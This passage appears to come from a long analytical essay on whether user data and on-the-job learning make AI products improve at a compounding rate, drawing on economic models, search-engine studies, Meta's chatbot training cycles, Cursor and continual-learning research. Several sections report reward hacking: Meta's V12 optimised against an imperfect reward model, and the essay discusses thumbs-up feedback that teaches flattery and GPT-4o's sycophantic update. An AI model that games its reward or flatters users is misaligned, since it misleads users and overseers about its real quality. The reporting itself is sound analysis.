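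If, for example, a = 0.1 and n = 2, doubling the data raises quality by 7 per cent, and doubling quality quadruples use. Use responds strongly to quality, but a × n is only 0.2. In the long run the stock of data grows as time to the power 1.25 and quality as time to the power 0.125, so each doubling of quality takes 2^8, or 256, times as long as the one before. On this curve, a company that reached a given quality after one year would take until year 256 to double it.

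The feedback still helps, because the same doubling would take 1,024 times as long if use stayed constant however good the product became. The company could truthfully say that its users improve the product and that the improvements attract more users, even as its progress slowed almost to a halt. For the data to compound with a = 0.1, n would have to be 10, which means a product twice as good would need to attract 1,024 times as much use. Even then, the number of people and the hours in their day would eventually limit use.

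The company's record might look exponential for another reason. Suppose use also grows by 50 per cent a year because more people are getting internet access or hearing about AI. With the same a and n, quality then grows steadily by about 5 per cent a year. This growth comes from the expanding market, as it came from the growing staff in Jones's model, and it fades once the market stops expanding.

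Data also go stale. Conversations about last year's software are less useful when the software has changed, and a model's makers may already have fixed the mistakes recorded in old logs. If a fraction μ of the stock loses its value each year, the equation becomes

dD/dt = D^(a×n) − μD

When a × n is below 1, the stock of data grows until new data only replace what goes stale. Suppose a × n is 0.2, a tenth of the data go stale each year, and a company starts with one unit of data and at first collects one unit a year. Its stock levels off at about 18 units, and its quality at about a third above the starting level. When a × n is above 1, staleness means that a company needs a minimum stock of data to grow. Below that minimum, its data go stale faster than its users replace them, while a larger rival can grow at an accelerating rate.

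Quality may also have a ceiling, since a speech recognition system cannot get more than every word right. If the gap between the system and its ceiling shrinks in proportion to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data, halving the gap takes 1,024 times as much data. As quality levels off, so does the use it attracts, and each halving takes about a thousand times as long as the one before. The loop can't compound near the ceiling, however eager customers are for a better product, because so little improvement is left for them to respond to.

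A product may keep improving after its performance on one task levels off, because users can bring it new kinds of tasks. People who first ask a chatbot for recipes may later ask for legal advice, and the first data from a new field are very useful. The simple equation leaves this out. But for the whole product to keep compounding, new fields would have to open quickly enough to offset the declining returns in all the old ones.

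### Economists' models of data

Economic models of data reach apparently conflicting conclusions because they assume different things about what data do. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) starts from a loop in which data help firms grow and larger firms generate more data. It assumes that firms use data to make predictions, such as what customers will want. Better predictions raise profits, but further improvements are worth less as predictions become more accurate.

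The benefit of additional data can shrink quickly. When a firm estimates an average from independent observations, doubling the number of observations halves the expected squared error. If the error starts at 100, the first doubling reduces it by 50 and the seventh by less than 1. The error cannot fall below zero, and some events remain unpredictable however much data the firm has. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that accumulating predictive data cannot sustain long-run growth by itself, just as accumulating machines cannot in older growth models.

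In the short run, however, Farboodi and Veldkamp's model has increasing returns. A new firm with little data learns a lot from its first customers, so it may accept losses or give its app away to collect more. This could explain why people who watch young companies believe the feedback loop compounds, and why that belief is a poor guide to what mature companies can expect. The long-run limit depends on the assumption that data are used only for prediction. When Farboodi and Veldkamp let data contribute to research instead, data can sustain growth.

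Other models have different limits. In *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021), data's contribution to growth is bounded because consumers withhold some of their data over privacy concerns. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia let data from one task improve performance on another, as with the chatbot that moves from recipes to law. Their model economy may end up partly or fully automated, depending on the conditions. But even on the path to full automation, they find that progress is always slow in the long run, although spillovers between tasks can make growth more varied at first.

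Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, ask which of two competing firms will win. They distinguish learning across users from learning within users. Google Maps learns across users when it predicts traffic from all its drivers' journeys, while a thermostat learns within users when it adjusts to one household. Learning within users gives each customer a reason to stay but does not improve the product for anyone else. In their main model, a firm learns in every period when it makes sales, up to a threshold beyond which more data add nothing.

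If the firms learn only across users, one that wins a period also wins every later one. Those repeated wins don't show that its improvements compound, since its product may have stopped improving early on. Suppose customers value two new products equally at 10, and the winner's data raise its product's value by 3, then by 2, then by 1, and after that not at all. The winner's product stops growing in value but stays 6 ahead of the rival's, because the rival has never had customers to learn from.

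Such a lead is not always safe. Hagiu and Wright show that an entrant with less data can win if it can eventually create more value from that data, since it can afford to charge low prices while it learns. In *Data-enabled learning*, a later article for a general audience, they add that data need not create network effects, and that when it does, they are usually weaker than ordinary network effects. So when Hagiu (2024) writes of "compounding competitive advantage" in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, "compounding" describes one firm's position relative to its rivals, whereas Premise 3 is about how fast the technology improves.

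Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, also study competition between firms, in this case AI developers. Their model includes data that go stale and a threshold above which a small lead grows until one firm dominates. However, the general technological frontier advances at a constant rate set outside the model, 10 per cent a year in their simulations, so crossing the threshold changes which firm leads but not how fast the frontier advances.

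The threshold itself is also flawed. Zhang and Zhang express it as a ratio between the rate at which firms turn use into data and the rate at which the data go stale. But they derive it for a steady state, where the stock of data has adjusted until new data exactly replace stale data. The two rates then cancel in their inequality, and whether one firm takes over depends on other things, such as how readily customers switch to a better model. Their claim that the ratio decides the outcome therefore fails, though a data loop could still make a market unstable.

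The same model has increasing returns to computing power and data. If both inputs double, output rises by a factor of 2^1.3, or almost 2.5. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that technical measures of language models show diminishing returns. They choose the exponent of 1.3 because they think economic value rises faster and faster as language models cross thresholds of usefulness, such as being able to write code. That may be true, but it is an assumption of their economic model, so the model can't be evidence for it.

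In *Structural Dissolution*, Li and Zhao (2026) make the boldest claim. They argue that a "data refinement loop" has increasing returns, because each unit of activity both produces output and improves the system's capacity to produce more. In this loop, activity produces data that improve a model, and the better model captures richer data. One of their examples is a ski slope whose value compounds as it becomes a source of data for digital instruction. But each unit of use also does both things for the company with a = 0.1 and n = 2, and the improvement from each unit still shrinks. Going from 1 unit of data to 2 raises its quality by 7 per cent, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by 0.1 per cent. To establish increasing returns, Li and Zhao would need a reason to think that later units improve the system more than earlier ones did.

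### The choice of scale

The disagreement about returns in Zhang and Zhang's model comes partly from how they measure AI. Progress slows down when measured by the accuracy of an AI model's predictions and speeds up when measured by the economic value they assume. Both can describe the same series of AI models because capability has no natural unit. A two-kilogram object is twice as heavy as a one-kilogram object whichever units the scales use, but nobody can say in the same sense that one chatbot is twice as capable as another.

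The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, illustrates the problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For their calculations they define capability as e^ECI, where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718, which makes the newer model almost nine million times as capable. If the index rises by the same number of points every year, progress across the same models is linear when measured by ECI and exponential when measured by e^ECI.

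Their test for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem. They define capability as e^ECI and estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. If they had divided the index by ten before taking the exponential, the figure would be 0.65 per cent, but each 1 per cent gain in capability would represent ten times as many index points and speed up research by ten times as much. The product of the two elasticities, which determines the strength of the loop, would therefore be the same. A claim that capability itself is accelerating does depend on the scale, because a different scale can turn a curve that bends upwards into a straight line.

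The condition on user data doesn't depend on the scale used to measure quality either, for the same reason. Replacing quality in the earlier example with its eighth power makes it grow in proportion to time instead of time to the power 0.125, which looks like much faster improvement. But a rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and n falls from 2 to 0.25, leaving their product at 0.2. These values change because the same extra use now corresponds to a much larger change in measured quality.

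A company could test for compounding without measuring quality, because data, unlike quality, can be counted. It would need to find out whether having 1 per cent more data causes its users to generate at least 1 per cent more new data per month, with the size of the market and its other spending on the product unchanged. Two equal days of conversations count as twice as many records as one, and if the later records mostly repeat the information in the earlier ones, the value of a is low.

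## Training on user data: what deployed systems show

The oldest evidence on the user-data loop comes from search engines, which rank results partly by which links people click. Economists have measured how much extra data improve the results and how much those improvements increase use. User data compound only if the product of these two elasticities is at least 1.

### Search engines

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Cliqz, a small search engine company in Munich. One night in April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries with twelve different amounts of its click data, from all of it down to a thousandth. Research assistants and online workers then rated a sample of the results without knowing how much data Cliqz had used.

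For the most popular 5 per cent of queries, ratings of Cliqz's results stopped rising once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. On the remaining queries, which accounted for 74 per cent of searches, Cliqz did much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data.

Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. Klein and colleagues expect retraining would have made the results worse, so the experiment may understate the value of data. But Cliqz also rounded each reduced click count down to a whole number, so a link with a single click lost it as soon as Cliqz removed any data. This could exaggerate the damage to results for rare queries.

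Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied Bing, a much larger search engine. They followed 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year, and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Clicks can also change because interest in a term changes, as when a news story gets old, so they counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different result first.

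Each doubling of past searches added a roughly constant amount to the click-through rate. Going from one search to 5,000, or about twelve doublings, added 6.1 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work, partly because they fitted the curve to new queries but applied it to all queries.

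Other studies found gains of a similar size. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) used Yahoo records, and Allcott and colleagues put the resulting estimate at 3 to 5 points over the same range of searches. Klein and colleagues report that Schaefer and Sapi found faster learning when the search engine also had personal information about its users. They also cite an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine, where losing access to the market leader's data reduced clicks on suggested searches by 4.6 per cent.

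Size partly explains the difference between Cliqz and Bing. The rarest queries in Cliqz's data occurred about once a week, so even a few more clicks could add a lot of information. Bing had already collected far more data on most of the queries it received. If each doubling of data brings about the same improvement, a small company can gain a great deal by catching up, while a large one needs enormous amounts of new data to improve modestly.

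The link from better results to more use also looks weak. Allcott and colleagues paid some of the 2,354 people in their field experiment to use Bing. They also used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for a randomly chosen group. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

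The formula Allcott and colleagues fitted implies that doubling Bing's searches would raise its click-through rate by about 0.6 percentage points, or 2.6 per cent, so the elasticity of quality with respect to data is about 0.04. For the data to compound, a 1 per cent higher click-through rate would have to attract more than 25 per cent more searches, which seems unlikely given how little people responded to reversed results. When Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Bing all of Google's click data and let the feedback loop run, Google's share of the American desktop market stayed at 88.9 per cent.

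American courts have taken the advantage of scale more seriously. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this scale helped it improve its results and keep competitors out. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Whether sharing would help rivals much is still in dispute, and a lasting lead for Google is not in itself evidence of compounding.

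### One cycle at Meta

A chatbot's replies are harder to learn from than a list of links, because a click on a link shows fairly directly what the person wanted. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta handled this over 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to chat more often and for longer, so it was not mainly trying to make the answers more accurate. One cycle went as follows:

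1. Meta logged users' conversations with the current version. Contractors and specialist staff also chatted with it through an internal interface.
2. Software removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks, discarded near-duplicates and balanced what remained. No single character could supply more than 3 per cent of the conversations.
3. Paid annotators read some of these conversations or held their own. They chose the more engaging of two replies, marked particular faults and rewrote poor replies.
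4. The team trained reward models on these choices. A reward model gives each reply a score that predicts how much an annotator would like it. The team needed one because nobody can calculate directly how changing one of the chatbot's weights would affect the number of days on which people return.
5. The chatbot was then ready for training. It first learned to imitate high-scoring replies, and reinforcement learning then made such replies more likely.
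6. In a seven-day A/B test, the team gave the new version to randomly chosen users and compared them with a similar group that kept the old one. Each group usually received 10 per cent of the traffic.
7. Meta released the new version, and its conversations became raw material for the next cycle.

The team started training from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model. Between cycles, the team mainly carried over its datasets, reward models and experience of what had gone wrong.

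### Results from version to version

The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024. The table shows the eight that followed. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user chatted, and depth is activity per user who chatted at all. Both columns give the percentage change from the previous version. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, on prompts from the public and on prompts from internal testers.

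| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
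| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. Their figures show that seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, because V8 lost breadth and V12 lost depth. Only four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically significant gains on both measures.

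V12 failed because the team trained it too hard against an imperfect reward model. The reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those the annotators judged. Reinforcement learning can push a chatbot beyond that range, towards replies that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. V12 won 70.7 per cent of comparisons on public prompts but only 43.7 per cent on internal ones, and real users chatted less.

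Nie and colleagues responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65 per cent, and ideally near 60. They say later versions kept to it, but V14 reached 68.1 per cent on public prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign than a high value for one of them.

The lifts do not grow steadily from version to version. If each lift lasted beyond its test week, the eight together would raise breadth by about 21 per cent and depth by about 74 per cent. But the gaps between releases grew from about three weeks in the autumn to almost six weeks by the end. The combined lifts fell from about 2.5 per cent a month in breadth and 8 per cent in depth between V7 and V11 to about 2 and 6 per cent between V11 and V15.

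This apparent slowdown may be chance, because there are few versions and the measurements are noisy. The data don't rule out a constant monthly growth rate, which would count as compounding while it lasted. Breadth could not keep growing at that rate indefinitely, because users cannot chat on more than 100 per cent of days. A steady rate also would not show that the user-data loop caused the growth, since the team was adding other things to the product at the same time.

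### What produced Meta's gains

Some of the improvement came from new features. In September 2024 Meta let users ask a character for pictures, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, almost exactly V9's whole gain. With V10, the characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's improvement. Switching to a different reinforcement learning method raised breadth by another 1.5 per cent in its own test. Meta could have made any of these changes without learning from users' conversations.

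The main training signal came from annotators paid by Meta. The team also trained models to predict signals from ordinary users, such as whether they gave a thumbs-up or continued the conversation within ten minutes. But these signals proved misleading. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying goodnight, so a chatbot trained on these reactions would learn to flatter. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question.

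For these reasons, the team did not use the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. It used only two, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, as extra scores when choosing replies for the chatbot to imitate. The public supplied realistic conversations, but most of the judgement about which replies were good came from paid people.

Almost all of the reduction in replies that broke a character's instructions came before launch. Their share fell from 26.6 per cent in V2 to 7.5 per cent in V7, the last version before the public launch, and then to 5.8 per cent in V8. Much of the improvement came from annotators' corrections, so a few testers and paid workers were enough to achieve it.

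Meta had more conversations than it could use, so the volume of data did not limit the product. Part of the team's work was choosing a manageable sample. But recent conversations were valuable. In one test, the team trained two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of older versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth.

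The reward models also needed fresh data. A model trained on annotations up to September 2024 matched the annotators' choices on 72.5 per cent of September's comparisons of logged replies, but on only 57.2 per cent of October's, where guessing would give 50. Adding October's annotations raised that month's figure to 72.1 per cent. Later reward models did as well on September's comparisons as the original had. Still, much of each month's work went into keeping up with a changing product and its users.

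The model improved at this task but got worse at some others. V7 scored 50.5 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0 per cent for the Llama model of the same size, and its score on one programming test fell from 86.0 to 66.6 per cent. Later versions recovered some of the loss in mathematics but did worse on that programming test. A chatbot can therefore become more popular with users while losing abilities that its developer would need for other products.

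### Code suggestions and advertisements

Two other companies get clearer signals from their users. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts what a programmer will type or change next. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key, or rejects it by carrying on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes training the model on these decisions as they came in. The company gave the model a reward for an accepted suggestion, a smaller penalty for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent, so that it would learn to make a suggestion only when acceptance was likely enough.

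Cursor needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for its next training step, whereas general-purpose models are usually released months apart. The company reported that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply only about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions for the same amount of coding. Programmers benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the model did not do noticeably more of their work.

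Meta has also trained a model to write advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture, so Meta has records of which texts attracted more clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used these records to train a reward model. They then compared the resulting writing assistant with an earlier one that imitated good examples, in a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers. Ads from advertisers who had the new assistant had a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate.

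This is good evidence that user data can improve a model, since advertisers were randomly assigned to the new version. However, it measures a single step, from training by imitation to training on clicks. A second round of training on clicks would help only if the first had missed something. Training on clicks also favors advertisements that attract attention, whether or not customers are glad they bought the product.

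### An assistant with few users

Most companies that use AI have much less feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one improvement cycle for an assistant that answers Nvidia employees' questions. The assistant serves a workforce of more than 30,000, but only about 800 people used it in a typical week. In three months, users gave it 729 positive and 495 negative ratings.

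The assistant first routes each question to one of seven specialised components. It sometimes chose the wrong one. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. The team found 26 such mistakes among the 495 negative ratings. They also used another AI model to check the wider records for routing mistakes. It flagged 140 cases, but only 32 were real.

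These examples from user feedback helped the team replace the router with a much smaller model, which made the assistant cheaper. Both versions chose correctly 96 per cent of the time, but the new one took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

The assistant also rewords questions before searching for documents, and it sometimes misread company abbreviations. The team read 250 of the complaints, found ten suspected examples of this error and selected four. A larger language model then produced 5,000 artificial examples based on those four. Training on them raised rewording accuracy from 73.8 to 77.5 per cent, but the test questions came from the same artificial set, so the improvement for employees may differ.

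Shukla and colleagues did not attribute the other 91.5 per cent of negative ratings to either kind of mistake. Company policy also restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, and staff had to remove personal information before anyone could analyse the data. Even at a company that designs chips for AI models, getting a few useful lessons from three months of use took a lot of human work.

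### When feedback makes a model worse

One clear example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it scored well on standard tests and users seemed to like it in A/B tests.

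The A/B test could not catch this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. People may enjoy a flattering reply when they read it but be worse off for it later. Nie and colleagues saw the same danger in the thumbs-up ratings people left at the end of conversations with Meta's characters. To avoid it, a developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as expert review or a check on whether the advice was correct.

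A model trained on user conversations also learns partly from its own earlier output, because the conversations include the chatbot's previous replies and a language model tends to continue in the style it finds there. To test this, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so that using them would earn no reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied those already in the conversations. The team now cleans the conversations before using them.

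### Training on text written by AI

The same problem could affect the whole web if much of its text comes from language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. Each model made more mistakes than the last, and the text gradually lost its variety, an effect they called model collapse.

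When models train on the output of other models, rare facts and expressions disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human writing. Even if a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, a 1,000-word sample of its output has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the word. A model trained only on a sample without the word will never use it, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output.

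Later researchers questioned how far this applies to real developers. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that the worst results come from throwing away the old data in each round. When they kept the original human text and added the generated text, the errors stopped growing. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

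Developers also don't have to train on everything a model writes. If a program can check mathematical answers, training on only the correct ones adds information that the model's raw output did not contain. Model collapse is therefore an avoidable risk, but it weakens the idea that more use automatically means more useful data, because even a large number of unchecked AI replies posted online may improve the next model very little.

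### Losing public sources of data

AI can also reduce the supply of human writing. Programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers at Stack Overflow, a public website whose archive has been useful for training models to write code. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) estimated that activity on the site fell by about 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were less helpful.

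Many programmers presumably began asking ChatGPT their questions instead, so OpenAI privately received questions that any developer could once have read in public. This might strengthen OpenAI's user-data loop while making it harder for its competitors to collect data.

Private conversations with a chatbot are a poor substitute for a forum as training data, even for the company that receives them. On Stack Overflow, an experienced programmer may explain something that no model has learned, and others can correct it. In a chatbot's records, the answer usually comes from the model, and the person may leave without saying whether it worked. A record of a programmer running and fixing the suggested code would be more valuable, which may explain some of the interest in coding tools such as Cursor.

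### User data and the strongest models

Developers do not publish how much of their leading models' improvement comes from customers' conversations. There are several reasons to think this contribution is limited, at least for abilities such as mathematics and programming. One is that OpenAI and Anthropic do not by default train on data from their business customers, who pay partly to keep their documents and code private. This excludes much of the most valuable professional use.

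Until August 2025, Anthropic did not by default train on conversations from its consumer products either, yet its Claude models were already among the strongest. It then began asking consumers whether it could use their chats and coding sessions, so it evidently expected the data to be useful.

Developers can now replace some user data with tasks that their own systems generate. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company ByteDance trained a model to operate computers and phones by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The current model attempts many tasks, and a checking step sorts the attempts. Good ones go into a small training set, and the rest go into a broader set for an earlier stage of training. ByteDance then trains the next version on both sets and repeats the process.

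Software creates many of the tasks. For example, it can turn a Wikipedia article into a research question by removing the details that would give the subject away and making the rest vaguer. The model then has to browse the web to identify the subject. Since the software started with the answer, it can check the model's answer without a customer or an expert. For computer games, a short script checks the result by reading the score.

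Other tasks have no such answer. For general work on websites, a version of the model itself judges whether an attempt succeeded, using the attempt's history and last five screenshots. This allows training on more kinds of work, but if the judge is too generous, the model can learn to repeat its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on such tasks raised the model's success rate from 83.7 to 88.2 per cent on a benchmark of 300 tasks across 136 websites. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also describes the loop as self-reinforcing because a better model produces a higher proportion of good attempts. But that proportion cannot pass 100 per cent, and a model learns little from tasks it already completes every time. For the model to keep improving, the team has to supply harder tasks and enough computing power to run them. The team already used several thousand virtual computers.

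ByteDance still needed human annotators. Records of clicks show what someone did but not why, and models trained on them tended to copy the actions without the reasoning. The team first asked annotators to add explanations to recordings afterwards, but the annotators could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. The team then installed software on the annotators' own computers and asked them to explain their thinking aloud as they worked. In a further stage, annotators watched the model work and stepped in when it chose a bad action.

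These methods work best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. They help less with writing a condolence letter or a lesson plan, because the quality of the result depends on the people who use it. Customers also bring problems that a developer would not have thought to generate. User data may therefore do more to make a model widely useful than to improve its mathematics.

A developer could directly measure how much customers' conversations improve a model by training one copy on them and another on conversations from paid testers, spending the same amount on each, and letting new customers try both. Meta's comparison of recent and older prompts was a step towards such a test, but Meta trained both copies on data from customers.

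## Systems that learn while they are being used

An AI system that learned on the job would literally get better through use. What it learns can be stored in the current conversation, in notes outside the model, or in the model's weights. Where it is stored determines how long the lesson lasts and who benefits.

| Where the lesson goes | What changes | How long it lasts | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
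| Current conversation | The text the model reads before replying | Until the conversation ends or grows too long | The person in that conversation |
| Stored notes and skills | Files or a database outside the model | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Anyone whose assistant can read the store, usually one person or firm |
| Weights | The model itself | Until later training overwrites them | Everyone who uses the updated model |

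### Learning within a conversation

A language model can use what it has just read without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In a 2024 test, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a dictionary and example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

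The model calculates a set of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads, and uses those numbers as it writes. It uses them only in that conversation, so Gemini would have needed the grammar book again in the next conversation.

### Notes and reusable skills

An AI system can keep lessons beyond one conversation by storing notes. Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) with the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of the puzzles at first. It then found that a short program could search the combinations, saved the program in its notes and reused it, and its success rate rose to 99 per cent. This one skill left almost no room for further improvement on the puzzles.

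The gains can be much less reliable on harder work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, with and without a store of lessons from feedback received during use. On one block of 24 tasks, each attempted four times, the model Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without the store and 22 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 to 19. Even with the store, Mistral Large never succeeded on all four attempts at the same task. The block is only part of the benchmark, so the overall gain may differ.

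Most of the learning in AI products also relies on stored text, according to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*. Choosing when to show that text to the model is difficult. The essay's example is Claude's memory feature, which may connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

A bad note can also do lasting damage. *How AI Lets Tools Enter a Compounding State*, another chapter of *The Third Paradigm of Compound Growth*, warns that people may reuse a poor template and then use the results as examples for later work. It also stresses that notes improve a firm's own system, not the model.

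### Updating the weights

Cursor has extended the method behind its Tab feature to Composer, a model that edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a retraining cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and tests the new version before releasing it.

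In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the programmers' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains were measured with real users, but they are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced them. Composer is also a borderline case of continual learning, because its weights stay fixed between releases, which makes it a rapid series of versions. One programmer's correction has little effect unless many other people respond in a similar way.

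A chatbot user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses these messages as a training signal. Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets a full page and replies that three sentences would do. With that complaint in view, the model can predict what it should have written. Training compares the probability the model gives each word of the original reply with and without the complaint. If the model was 90 per cent likely to continue past the third sentence without the complaint and 20 per cent likely with it, training lowers the first figure towards the second, so next time the model is more likely to stop there without being told.

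This method is called self-distillation because the model without the extra information learns from the same model with it. Training on WildChat, an existing archive of real chatbot conversations, improved the model's scores for following instructions without reducing its other abilities. The experiment tested a way of learning from users, but on saved conversations rather than in a system people were using.

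*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) combines notes with weight updates. The model first extracts general lessons from many attempts at its tasks, and training then builds these lessons into its weights. The improved model goes back into use, where its attempts should be better and provide better lessons for the next round.

### What companies offer

Several companies now sell parts of this process. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes Trajectory, a start-up that adapts openly available models to each customer and periodically retrains them on their failures. One of its first customers, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants and learns from conversations its AI had to hand over to a person. Datawizz (2026) announced a similar service in January. The service tests each update against recent customer traffic before release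 and lets customers choose how often to retrain. In June, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported that MVTec had added a continual-learning feature to its factory-camera software so that it could adapt to changes in production.

These services mostly retrain at intervals. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that successful online learning had so far meant learning the same thing from millions of users. His example was Cursor's Tab feature, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. A human colleague might learn a great deal from one person's working session, but the session contains too little data for ordinary weight updates.

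### Forgetting

Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can overwrite what it already knew. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and, according to Transformer, it remains just as hard to avoid in large language models.

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose a model has a single weight, which works best at 2 for the old task and at 6 for the new one, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training only on the new task moves the weight from 2 to 6 and raises the old task's error from 0 to 16. Training on both moves it to 4, where each task has an error of 4. With a second weight used only for the new task, both errors could be zero.

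IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three kinds of remedies for forgetting. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Dynamic architectures add capacity.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a more selective update reduces forgetting. They taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when they retrained all the weights, and by 71 per cent when they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the fixed original ones. Their own method changed only the entries in a large memory bank that were most specific to the new facts. The model learned as many facts this way as with the other methods, and its score fell by 11 per cent. Lin has since co-founded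 Engram, whose website describes its models as "always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found replay important for a different reason. An agent in the real world usually can't try the same situation again, so the system stores the agent's attempts and trains on them repeatedly. On an adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later situations than in-context learning did and caused less forgetting. This result favours learning in the weights, but it comes from one task.

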